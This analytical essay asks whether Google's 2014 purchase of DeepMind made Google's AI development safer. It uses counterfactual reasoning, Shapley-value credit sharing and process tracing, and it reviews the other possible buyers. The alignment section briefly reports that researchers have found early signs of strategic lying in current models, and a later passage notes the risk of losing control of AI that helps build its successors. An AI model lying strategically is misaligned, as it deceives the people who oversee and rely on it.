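# Google without DeepMind as the baseline for judging DeepMind's safety record

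## DeepMind's place inside Google, 2010 to 2026

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014. For the next nine years Google had two large AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in the United States. In April 2023 it merged them into Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. DeepMind's founders had talked about the dangers of advanced AI before they had a product, and they asked Google for safety conditions when they sold the company. It is hard to establish whether any of this made Google a safer developer of AI, because Google had able researchers of its own and its own reasons to be careful.

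| Date | Event | Who ran the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind | Hassabis, with private investors behind him |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Hassabis, still in London, with Google as owner |
| 2015 to 2021 | DeepMind's leaders negotiate for partial independence from Google and fail to get it | Hassabis |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind | Hassabis as chief executive, with Jeff Dean of Google Brain as chief scientist |
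| August 2026 | Hassabis gives up the chief executive's post and becomes chairman | Koray Kavukcuoglu as senior vice president, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai |

### The founders and their aim

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a gifted teenage programmer. He later took a doctorate in neuroscience. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, he did so in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at almost every kind of mental work. Legg, a New Zealander, had written his doctoral thesis on the theory of superintelligent machines. He and Hassabis met at a neuroscience unit of University College London. Suleyman was the entrepreneur of the three. DeepMind (2019) announced his departure, and he now heads Microsoft AI, according to Gizmodo.

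DeepMind set out to build AGI, and products were a much lower priority. Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI. One test he proposes is whether a system could come up with general relativity from only the information Einstein had (Perrigo, 2025, *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*).

DeepMind pursued this through games. A game provides a score and endless chances to practise, so a program can learn by trial and error and researchers can see at once whether it is improving. In 2013 DeepMind published a system that learned to play Atari video games from the raw picture on the screen, without being told the rules. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind later built AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received half of the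 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, though, and the Atari system was closer to what the founders wanted because the same code could learn one game after another.

The talk of danger followed from the aim, because a machine that can do any mental task can also do the ones people rely on to control machines, such as planning, persuading, and designing the next machine. Legg held this view well before the company had much to show. TIME reports that in a 2011 interview he gave even odds that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* quotes him that same year calling AI the "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. When the interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to lead to human extinction, Legg put the chance of that happening within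 about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg helped start a company to build AGI despite believing this. He thought at the time that safety work faced a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on how a human-level AI would work, so abstract analysis of how to make one safe would be shaky until somebody understood it more concretely. This argument is convenient for a person who wants to build AGI, but it isn't obviously wrong, since a good deal of today's safety research consists of experiments on kinds of system that did not exist in 2011.

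Legg's early warnings are decent evidence of what he believed. He told TIME that he would often bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, and many of them found the subject "completely bonkers", so he was hardly trying to seem respectable. DeepMind's first investors did not share that reaction. A *Book Review* of Mallaby's book on the blog Millicosm says that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for believers in superhuman AI, where they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned about such machines. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. Another *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian. The founders risked very little by talking about superhuman machines to that audience, so their warnings are weaker evidence of what they would have given up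 for their beliefs. The sale to Google was the first big occasion on which they had something to give up.

### What Google already had

DeepMind sold to Google because it needed money. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing, according to the LessWrong review, and Hassabis, who disliked spending his time on fundraising, reluctantly accepted the idea of Google as an owner. Google bought the company after reported talks between DeepMind and Facebook had ended, and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* gives the price as around $650 million, though other press estimates were lower.

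Google already had plenty of AI researchers when it bought DeepMind. Jeff Dean had co-founded Google Brain in 2011 to work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Reuters notes that Dean was by then revered in the company because he and his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat had built much of the infrastructure Google runs on. So Google Brain began with the trust of the people who controlled the computers, and a laboratory bought from outside would have to earn that trust. In March 2013 Google also bought DNNresearch, a tiny company that Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had formed with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The three had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin the year before, which persuaded much of the field that deep learning worked.

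DeepMind brought Google a strong group of researchers, expertise in training AI by trial and error, and founders who spoke openly about AGI and its risks. Google was already doing deep learning at the highest level, so without DeepMind it would still have been one of the strongest AI companies in the world in 2014.

After the purchase, Hassabis kept running DeepMind from London, separately from Dean's group, Google Brain. From 2015, DeepMind's leaders sought a spin-out, known internally as Project Mario, that would have made DeepMind partly independent of Google. The talks ended in 2021 without a spin-out. The separation between the two laboratories makes DeepMind harder to judge, because a decision Google made about AI before April 2023 may have come from DeepMind, Google Brain, or managers above both.

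### Language models and the merger

The large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, ended the separation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules that somebody wrote out. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next. After many repetitions over an enormous quantity of text, the network can write by producing a likely next word, adding it to the text, and starting again from the longer text. Perrigo describes such models as grown from the ground up, which is why their makers and users keep finding new behaviour in them after training.

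A chatbot is a language model trained further to hold a conversation. Building one and releasing it are separate decisions, and Google had built chatbots for some time before it let the public use one. A company can choose how much access to give outsiders. It can publish a paper about a model and give nobody access, admit a few testers, or open a website to everyone. It can also publish the weights, after which anyone can run a copy and the company can't withdraw it. Hassabis favours testing models for dangerous capabilities first, releasing them gradually, and keeping the weights of the most powerful ones private, so that Google can withdraw a model if a danger is discovered late.

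Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. This is difficult because training rewards something measurable, which is seldom exactly what the designers want. If people score a chatbot's answers, for instance, training pushes it towards answers that score highly, which can include confident falsehoods. Perrigo calls alignment an unsolved scientific problem and reports that researchers have already found early signs of trouble in current models, including strategic lying. AI safety also covers misuse, which alignment research does little to address. For example, a terrorist could use a perfectly obedient model to help make a deadly virus.

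DeepMind came to language models late. According to the LessWrong review, around 2019 it underestimated scaling laws, the finding that these models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and fell behind for a while as a result. In November 2022 OpenAI, a rival laboratory, released ChatGPT, which Reuters says caught Google off guard. Pichai announced the merger in April 2023. Google DeepMind describes itself as a single, focused team that combines two of the world's leading laboratories and works to build AI "safely and responsibly". The merger gave Hassabis a larger post and less distance from Google's business, since the laboratory he ran was now responsible for the company's main AI product.

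He held that post for a little over three years. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis would become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The change came amid model delays and a series of departures. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, without the title of chief executive. Hassabis still advises on models and research, according to The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*, but a Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have few direct reports.

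Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle moved power back to Mountain View, Google's headquarters in California. Kavukcuoglu's move there from London in 2025, to be nearer the company's leaders, lends this some support (Morris, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*). But he came from within DeepMind. He joined in 2012, before the sale, started its deep-learning team and led the work on the Atari system. In November 2026 he said that AGI remained the guiding ambition and that being at the frontier was "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said that Google would keep human oversight of AI systems that help to build their successors, because of the risk of losing control.

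Dean left Google on the day of the announcement to start a research company, so the men who had led Google's two laboratories both stopped running its AI at the same time. Nolan reports that Dean said a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. He was talking about his new venture's research, but the same financial pressure affects anyone inside Google who wants to delay a product for safety reasons.

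### Effect and motive

Two questions about DeepMind are easily confused: whether it made Google's conduct safer than it would otherwise have been, and whether its people acted out of concern for safety. Answering the first requires an estimate of what Google would have done without DeepMind. The founders' sincerity does not settle this, since a manager who keeps a chatbot off the market only because he fears bad press may still prevent some harm. Their motives have to be judged by what they believed and what they were willing to give up for it, even if Google ignored them completely.

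When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Perrigo reports, Hassabis insisted on a contract clause barring military applications of its technology. Several corporate restructurings later, the clause is gone, and Google sells AI systems developed under Hassabis to armed forces, including Israel's. Even if Hassabis was sincere in 2014, that did not prevent these sales. He denies that he traded the clause for access to Google's computing power, and says DeepMind changed its position because the world had become much more dangerous. His account, even if true, does not show whether the clause limited Google's military sales while it was in force. That depends on what Google would have sold to armies in those years without it.

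## How to compare DeepMind with a Google that never bought it

Judging what DeepMind changed requires comparing Google with a version of itself that never bought DeepMind, which nobody can observe. Historians and political scientists often make such comparisons, and they call a claim about what would have happened under different circumstances a counterfactual. Fearon observed in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that scholars with few cases to study routinely test a supposed cause by imagining it absent, although the standing of the practice was unclear.

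Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, defends counterfactual history, which the historian E. H. Carr thought a parlour game. But Levy warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support what they already believe. An admirer of Hassabis can easily imagine that Google would have been reckless without DeepMind, and a sceptic can just as easily imagine that it would have been careful anyway.

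A fixed procedure makes this harder. It has four steps:

1. Choose one change to history and alter as little else as possible.
2. List the items in DeepMind's record to compare.
3. Estimate what Google would have done on each item, using evidence that DeepMind did not shape.
4. Judge people's motives separately.

### One change to history

The baseline is the course of events that would have followed if Google had not bought DeepMind in January 2014. Everything before that month stays the same, so Google still has Google Brain, Hinton's small company, and a search business to protect.

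Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed criteria for judging counterfactual arguments, and most later scholars have adopted them with some changes. An analyst should state the change and its supposed result clearly, rewrite as little history as possible, and make consistent assumptions. The reasoning should also fit established theory and known statistics, and rest on generalisations that make testable predictions about real cases. For example, the argument that Google would have held back a chatbot to protect its name relies on a generalisation about large companies with valuable brands, which an analyst can check against other such companies.

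Levy's example of a small rewrite is Al Gore winning the 2000 American presidential election, which required only a few different ballots in Florida. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a large rewrite, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the consequences. Google failing to buy DeepMind is a small rewrite, since DeepMind had already held talks with Facebook that came to nothing, but a Google whose managers care nothing about safety is a large one.

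The reason the deal fails also matters. Levy points out that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in June 1914, Austria's response would have depended on whether the gunman missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never fired. If Google walks away because it refuses to set up an ethics and safety board, the imagined Google is less interested in safety than the real one was, and the comparison will make DeepMind's record look better than it should. A dispute over price avoids this problem but leaves open who else might have bought DeepMind, which could affect Google through its competitors.

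It is easy to imagine an alternative history that contradicts itself. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have developed without railways, and assumed that other technologies, including the car, would have taken their place. Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology for cars could also have built railways. It would be an equivalent mistake to assume that Google would have hired many of DeepMind's researchers individually, and so kept its technical lead, but that nobody in the company would have shared their worries about AGI.

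Later events can also bring history back to its old course. Many accounts treat the Vietcong's 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku as an important cause of escalation in Vietnam. But McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, remarked that Pleikus were like streetcars, because another would be along shortly. Similarly, if concern about AI safety had not reached Google with DeepMind in 2014, it might have come a few years later with new employees or after an embarrassing product.

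The comparison gets harder with time. If a prediction depends on five steps, each with a 90% chance of happening given the ones before, there is a 59% chance that all five happen. With ten steps, the chance falls to 35%. An estimate of what Google would have done in 2015 therefore deserves more confidence than one for 2023, when nine years of unknown events would separate the imagined Google from the real one.

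Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, argues that many of the proposed criteria are unrealistic and too restrictive. This seems right about the statistical requirement, since there are no data on companies that nearly bought an AI laboratory and then released or withheld chatbots. Levy no longer treats that requirement as a strict condition and accepts other kinds of evidence, which seems right. But a counterfactual should still have to change little of the actual history and rest on consistent assumptions, because otherwise an analyst can get almost any baseline he likes.

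### What to compare

DeepMind's record includes the safety conditions of the sale, its part in decisions to withhold chatbots, its published safety research, its resistance to military work, and what became of its safety practices after the merger. The record must also include possible harms. For example, if the purchase alarmed other people into founding a rival laboratory, that belongs there even though DeepMind's founders did not intend it. Evaluators should list all these items before estimating anything, so that nobody drops one because the answer is unwelcome.

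Each item needs a claim specific enough to dispute, such as "Google would have released a public chatbot before ChatGPT appeared." Levy recommends this moderate level of detail. "Google would have been less safe" is too vague, while "Google would have opened a chatbot to the public in May 2021" is too specific, because each added detail makes a claim less likely to be right.

### Estimating what Google would have done

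Levy's model for this kind of work is a study by Frank Harvey, who asked whether Gore would have invaded Iraq as president. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, the views of his likely advisers, public opinion, the failures of American intelligence, and how Gore would probably have dealt with Saddam Hussein. He concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Other scholars dispute his conclusion, but Harvey looked closely at people whose beliefs few others in the debate had thought relevant.

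The relevant evidence about Google concerns the managers and researchers who would still have been there without DeepMind. It includes what they had already refused to release and why, how they treated employees who raised objections, and which regulators, customers or journalists they feared. Other large companies with reputations to protect are useful comparisons if they faced similar choices.

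The evidence must be independent of DeepMind's influence. A policy that DeepMind's leaders helped to write is poor evidence of what Google would have written alone. Google's conduct before January 2014 meets this requirement, but Google Brain was then less than three years old, and modern chatbots did not exist, so Google could not have chosen to withhold one. Google's later conduct offers much more material but is somewhat less independent, because the two laboratories shared an owner and could read each other's research. The best evidence is a decision that Google Brain or Google's managers made before DeepMind had given any opinion.

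Economists can estimate a missing baseline with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of cases that an event did not affect. The weights are chosen to make the average resemble the affected case before the event. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, illustrates the method with German reunification. The stand-in for West Germany is 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. The estimated effect of reunification is the gap between West Germany's later income per person and the stand-in's.

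Abadie notes that ordinary regression needs many instances of an event, which rules it out for the purchase of DeepMind. Synthetic control can handle a single affected case, but it needs suitable comparison companies and a good measure to compare, and both are missing here. Few companies resembled Google in 2013, and those that did were its competitors in AI. They may have changed their own plans when Google bought DeepMind, and Abadie warns that comparison cases give a biased estimate if the event affected them too. There is also no yearly figure for how safely a company develops AI. Even with such a figure, a modest effect from DeepMind would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other events that affected Google, including the release of ChatGPT.

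The estimate therefore has to come from judgement, which hindsight distorts. Levy cites substantial evidence that people who know how an event turned out overstate how likely that outcome was beforehand. ChatGPT's success makes releasing a chatbot look, in retrospect, like the obvious choice for a technology company, so a Google without DeepMind seems more likely to have released one early. This exaggerates whatever restraint DeepMind provided. Documents written before November 2022 are the best protection against this bias, because the people writing them did not know how the public would react.

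People with a stake in the comparison may also remember events in ways that suit them. DeepMind's former leaders have a reason to remember restraining Google, and Google's managers to remember needing no restraint. Levy opens his article with examples of politicians using counterfactuals in this way. In 2006 Hillary Clinton said she would not have voted to authorise the Iraq war if she had known in 2002 what she had since learned. That may well be true, but it was also useful to her. Hassabis's explanation of why DeepMind's bar on military work disappeared deserves the same caution. A recollection is more credible when it embarrasses the speaker or when a document from the time supports it.

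### The counterfactual difference

With both halves of the comparison in hand, the calculation is a subtraction:

**Counterfactual difference = what happened − what would have happened in the baseline**

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, expresses this comparison as the value of the world with an agent minus the value of the world without it. Only the first value can be observed, so any error in estimating the second, the baseline, changes the result by the same amount.

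The subtraction can give zero even when somebody acted well. In a hypothetical case, Google has a chatbot ready, and Google's managers and DeepMind's leaders would each block its release. Google would withhold the chatbot even without DeepMind, so DeepMind's counterfactual difference is zero. The managers' difference is also zero, because DeepMind's leaders would have blocked the release without them. This is called overdetermination, where each of two causes is enough to produce the outcome, so removing either one changes nothing. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. Each would have invented it without the other, so neither made a counterfactual difference.

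Real decisions are seldom so certain. Suppose Google would have withheld the chatbot with probability 0.90 without DeepMind and 0.97 with it. The counterfactual difference is seven percentage points. The chance of release falls from 10% to 3%, so DeepMind removes 70% of the risk that Google's managers would have left. If the release would have been very dangerous, this is a large benefit.

These probabilities apply before Google decides whether to release the chatbot. If Google then withholds it, the difference attributable to DeepMind is still 0.07. Replacing the 0.97 with 1 would raise the difference to 0.10, but the extra 0.03 is luck, since Google might have released the chatbot even with DeepMind's leaders at the company.

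In this example, the difference DeepMind makes depends entirely on what its leaders would do in the one case in ten that Google's managers would let through. One occasion on which the managers wanted to release a model and DeepMind's leaders stopped them is therefore better evidence of that difference than ten on which everybody agreed to withhold a model.

### Dividing the credit

Many people find it unfair that two cautious parties can both end up with no credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this. Each party's credit is the amount its arrival adds to the result, averaged over every order in which the parties could arrive one at a time.

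In the certain case, there are two parties, Google's managers and DeepMind's leaders, who can arrive in either order. Whichever party arrives first blocks the release, and the other adds nothing. Each party comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets half the credit.

The version with probabilities needs two more numbers, because the method also asks what would happen without the managers' caution. These are illustrative too:

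| Who is cautious | Chance that Google withholds the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Google's managers only | 0.90 |
| DeepMind's leaders only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.97 |

The 0.97 assumes that the two parties miss cases independently. Google's managers miss one case in ten and DeepMind's leaders miss three in ten, so both miss 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 of cases. DeepMind's leaders add 0.70 if they arrive first and 0.07 if they arrive second, for an average of 0.385. Google's managers add 0.90 or 0.27, for an average of 0.585. These averages are the two parties' shares of the credit, and they sum to 0.97. DeepMind's share is more than five times its counterfactual difference of 0.07.

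Sempere prefers the Shapley value partly because the shares always sum to the total, which counterfactual differences may not. If a project needs money from two donors, for example, each can claim the entire benefit, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Shapley values* calls double counting. A history of Google can make a similar mistake by crediting DeepMind for the withholding of every chatbot that Google held back, and then citing the same chatbots as proof that Google's managers were careful.

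Sempere also gives an example about blame, in which ten people each reproduce GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available, but the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, because the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage, which seems better for holding people responsible.

The argument for using the counterfactual difference is that it measures what somebody changed. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that the good a person achieves is the difference between what happens because of their actions and what would have happened anyway. But the same post calls the Shapley value indisputably correct where people cooperate, which is too strong. *Shapley values an introductory example* says that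 there is no mathematically "correct" way to assign credit, only methods with more or less attractive properties.

Critics of the Shapley value reply that it does not help anyone decide what to do, and that a bad counterfactual estimate should be replaced with a better one. They also object that it gives weight to situations that were never going to arise. To calculate DeepMind's share, one has to imagine a Google with no cautious managers, which is the kind of large change to history that Tetlock and Belkin advise against.

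The shares also depend on how one groups the parties, as Sempere admits. In one of his examples, a charity sends reminders that lead more people to get vaccinated. Its credit falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he counts the Indian government as ten agencies instead of one. Google's managers could likewise be counted as three parties, such as its lawyers, its press office and the heads of Google Brain. If each could have blocked the chatbot alone, DeepMind's share of the same decision would drop from a half to a quarter.

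The counterfactual difference is a better measure than the Shapley value of whether the purchase made Google safer, though the Shapley value is fairer for praising or blaming people. The difference has to cover the whole period, because caution that is redundant one year may be needed the next. Suppose a rival's success cuts the managers' chance of withholding the chatbot from 0.90 to 0.30, while DeepMind's leaders stay as firm as before. DeepMind's counterfactual difference then rises from 0.07 to 0.49. But the same commercial pressure might also weaken the resolve of DeepMind's leaders.

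A finding on any item has four parts: what happened, what Google alone would probably have done, the difference, and how sure one can be. In the illustrative case, Google withheld the chatbot. It would have done so alone with probability 0.90, and DeepMind raised that probability by 0.07, to 0.97. The uncertainty matters a great deal here, because if the evidence fits any baseline from 0.80 to 0.95, DeepMind's effect could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.02.

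### Judging motive

A company can hold back a product out of safety commitment, because it thinks the technology could cause serious harm, even if nobody would blame the company for it. It can also do so out of reputational risk aversion, because a public failure would damage its name, its business or its standing with regulators. Since either motive can lead a company to withhold a chatbot, the decision alone doesn't show which one was behind it. A release doesn't prove indifference to safety either, since people inside the company may have objected and been overruled.

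Political scientists look for motives through process tracing, the close study of evidence from inside a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes several tests that Stephen Van Evera proposed and Andrew Bennett developed. The tests differ in how much finding a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis and how much failing to find it weakens the hypothesis.

- A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to survive, although passing proves little. Suppose the hypothesis is that safety commitment led Google to withhold a chatbot. Somebody should then have assessed the possible harm before the decision. If nobody did, the hypothesis is in serious trouble.
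- A smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis that passes it, and failing does little damage. An example would be an email in which a manager predicts that the release would bring good publicity and no complaints, but refuses it because the chatbot could help someone make a weapon.
- A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the balance only slightly. The manager might have given a speech about the dangers of AI that month, which a worried person would do and so would someone looking after the company's image.

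Invented numbers make the contrast clearer. Suppose one of the two motives decided the matter, and an investigator starts by giving each a 50% chance of being the one that did.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if safety decided | Chance of finding it if reputation decided | Belief in safety if found | Belief in safety if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of harm (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
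| Email (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Speech (straw in the wind) | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

The calculation for the email is (0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.01), which gives 0.95. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, and the email is twenty times as likely under one motive as under the other. The speech is nearly as likely under both, so it hardly helps tell the motives apart.

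Which test a piece of evidence fits depends on the investigator's assumptions. Collier gives the example of a timid man suspected of a savage killing in the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". His timidity clears him only if timid people never commit savage murders. If they occasionally do, it is a straw in the wind, which is only weak evidence of his innocence. Similarly, a missing assessment of harm rules out the safety hypothesis only if managers who fear serious harm nearly always ask for one.

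Failing to find evidence means more when the search was thorough. A briefing on process tracing by TASO, a British centre for research on higher education, borrows the example of feeling in a pocket for change. Finding no coins is strong evidence that the pocket has none, because the search covers the whole pocket. Outsiders have seen only a small part of Google's internal correspondence, so their failure to find a revealing email is much weaker evidence that none exists.

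The table also assumes that only one motive was decisive, which may be false. Collier's *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) reports Zaks's warning that two explanations can both be true and work independently, in which case proof of one is no evidence against the other. For example, a manager may fear both a disaster and a bad headline, so an email about the headline would not show that he did not worry about a disaster.

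The solution is to look for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rival does not. For Google and DeepMind, that means looking at occasions when the two motives called for different decisions. A company that cares only about its reputation has little reason to delay a product when the press is mocking it for being slow, or to spend money on a danger the public has never heard of.

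## Who else might have bought DeepMind in 2013 and 2014

If Google had not bought DeepMind, it would still have been a company of at least fifty people with other interested buyers. Facebook negotiated for it and Elon Musk tried to buy it, though the founders had originally meant to stay independent. DeepMind's fate matters to the baseline because Google would have had to compete with it or hire its people, and because DeepMind's safety work would have continued under another owner or stopped.

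### How the founders came to sell

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would remain independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) traces his change of mind to the auction in which Hinton and his two students sold themselves to Google. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, first offered the three $12 million. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon gave up, Microsoft dropped out twice, and Google won at $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person. A start-up could not expect to keep its best researchers for long at those prices.

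DeepMind's investors were also losing patience. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that partners at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, kept asking whether there would be a product. Hassabis thought anyone who asked this did not understand AGI. Luke Nosek, the partner who sat in on DeepMind's board meetings, promised that the firm would lead the next funding round. At the last minute it declined to lead the third round but still invested. Phillips (2026), in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google*, writes that investors reneged and left DeepMind without the capital it needed. That seems too strong, since the round went ahead and, according to a source quoted by TheDomains (2014), DeepMind had secured more than $50 million by the time of the sale.

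By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook were pursuing DeepMind. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, had seen a demonstration of the Atari system, and Musk may have increased Page's interest by boasting to him about investing in DeepMind, according to the *Book review* on LessWrong. The founders told both companies they would sell only with a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee AGI.

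Sources give three explanations for why Facebook lost. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept their conditions. According to Mallaby's book, Hassabis left a dinner with Zuckerberg convinced that Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. *'Respect'* (Sharma, 2024) reports that Zuckerberg, speaking in August 2024 at an event held by the startup community South Park Commons, praised Hassabis for playing him off against Google.

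All three can be true at once, but they suggest different outcomes if Google had not bid. If Zuckerberg refused the conditions on principle, a DeepMind owned by Facebook would have had no formal safeguards. If Hassabis wanted Facebook only as leverage, he might not have sold to Zuckerberg at all, and DeepMind would have kept looking for money. Press reports from January 2014 cannot settle this, because they described it as unclear why the talks failed.

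Musk's attempt is harder to reconstruct. Fortune (2023) recounts, from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, that Musk urged Hassabis not to sell and told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Business Insider, citing the same book, reports that Musk and Nosek then tried to put together the money to buy DeepMind themselves. Phillips says that Musk's offer involved Tesla and SpaceX but names no source.

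The accounts also conflict on dates. Isaacson places Musk's approach to DeepMind in 2013, soon after Musk and Page quarrelled about AI at Musk's birthday party that year, while Mallaby has Musk trying to buy the company in early 2014. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two guests, describe such a quarrel at a birthday party in July 2015. The two men may well have argued more than once, but if they first fell out in 2015, the quarrel cannot explain a bid made before Google's purchase.

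### The price

Google did not announce what it paid, and published figures range from $400 million to $650 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014), published the day the news broke, put the price at more than $500 million. That is compatible with the $650 million in later reconstructions, but some writers have dropped the "more than" and report a flat $500 million. Part of the spread may also come from mistaking pounds for dollars, since British newspapers reported £400 million, which was worth about $660 million at the time.

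Knowing Facebook's offer would be more useful, because the gap between the two offers is roughly what the founders gave up by choosing Google. None of these accounts gives the amount, and they disagree about which company offered more. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) says Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Zuckerberg. But USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the university where Legg took his doctorate, cites analysts who told the Financial Times that Google had offered better terms. Both could be right if Facebook offered more to the founders personally and less to the other shareholders, or if "terms" included promises about research.

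### Facebook

Facebook could have afforded DeepMind. *How Zuck met Oculus* (Griffith, 2014) reports that within about two months of Google's deal, Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion and Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, for $2 billion. The price of Oculus was about three times what Google paid for DeepMind, which gives some support to Hassabis's impression of the dinner. But Facebook had also hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, in December 2013 to build an AI laboratory, so Zuckerberg was interested in AI. Facebook probably also had enough computing power, since it already ran data centres for more than a billion users.

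Without Google's offer, a DeepMind short of money would have been in a weak bargaining position, and Zuckerberg would have had even less reason to accept conditions he had already refused. Legg could still have hired people to work on safety, but they would have depended entirely on the goodwill of a company that had promised them nothing, and DeepMind would have had to share that company's attention with LeCun's group. Google would still have had Google Brain, but it would have faced a much stronger competitor. That could have made Google quicker to release products, which would count in favour of its purchase of DeepMind.

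### Musk's companies

Musk understood the founders' fears better than any other bidder, partly because he had learned one of them from Hassabis. Metz and colleagues write that over lunch at SpaceX, Musk told Hassabis he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

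Musk probably could not have paid for DeepMind. In 2015 Tesla was still years away from its first profitable year, and Thiel was unwilling to put in more money, so Musk would have needed other backers. According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it made a credible promise of enough computing power, and sources conflict on whether Google or Musk offered DeepMind more autonomy.

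None of these accounts records Musk's answer to the safety conditions. He might have welcomed the ban on military use, but he may not have accepted a board that could overrule him. In late 2017 he tried to take control of OpenAI, which he had helped to found, and join it to Tesla. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he more recently agreed in court that a safety risk he had just described also applied to xAI, his own AI company. According to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, he also admitted not knowing what "safety cards" are, although xAI issues them.

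This testimony concerns a different company more than a decade later, so it is weak evidence about 2014. It does suggest that an owner who fears AI will not necessarily manage it carefully. Musk might have supported DeepMind's safety work enthusiastically, or he might have withdrawn his support as soon as someone disagreed with him. The main consequence for Google would have been facing a smaller and poorer rival than Facebook, and Musk would have had less reason to start another laboratory.

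### Continued independence

DeepMind's first investors had paid $2 million for half the company. Mallaby estimates that Google spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research in the decade after the sale, or almost $1 billion a year. At that rate, the $50 million DeepMind raised before the sale would have lasted less than three weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because DeepMind would have chosen cheaper experiments on a smaller budget, but it would still have had to rent computers and match the salaries Google and Facebook were offering.

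The LessWrong review cites OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, as proof that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and Anthropic later took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. They also raised this money after AlphaGo and the early language models had shown investors what AI could do, while in 2014 DeepMind had little to show except a program that played Atari games. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as still scrambling for the kind of funding that DeepMind gets from its parent.

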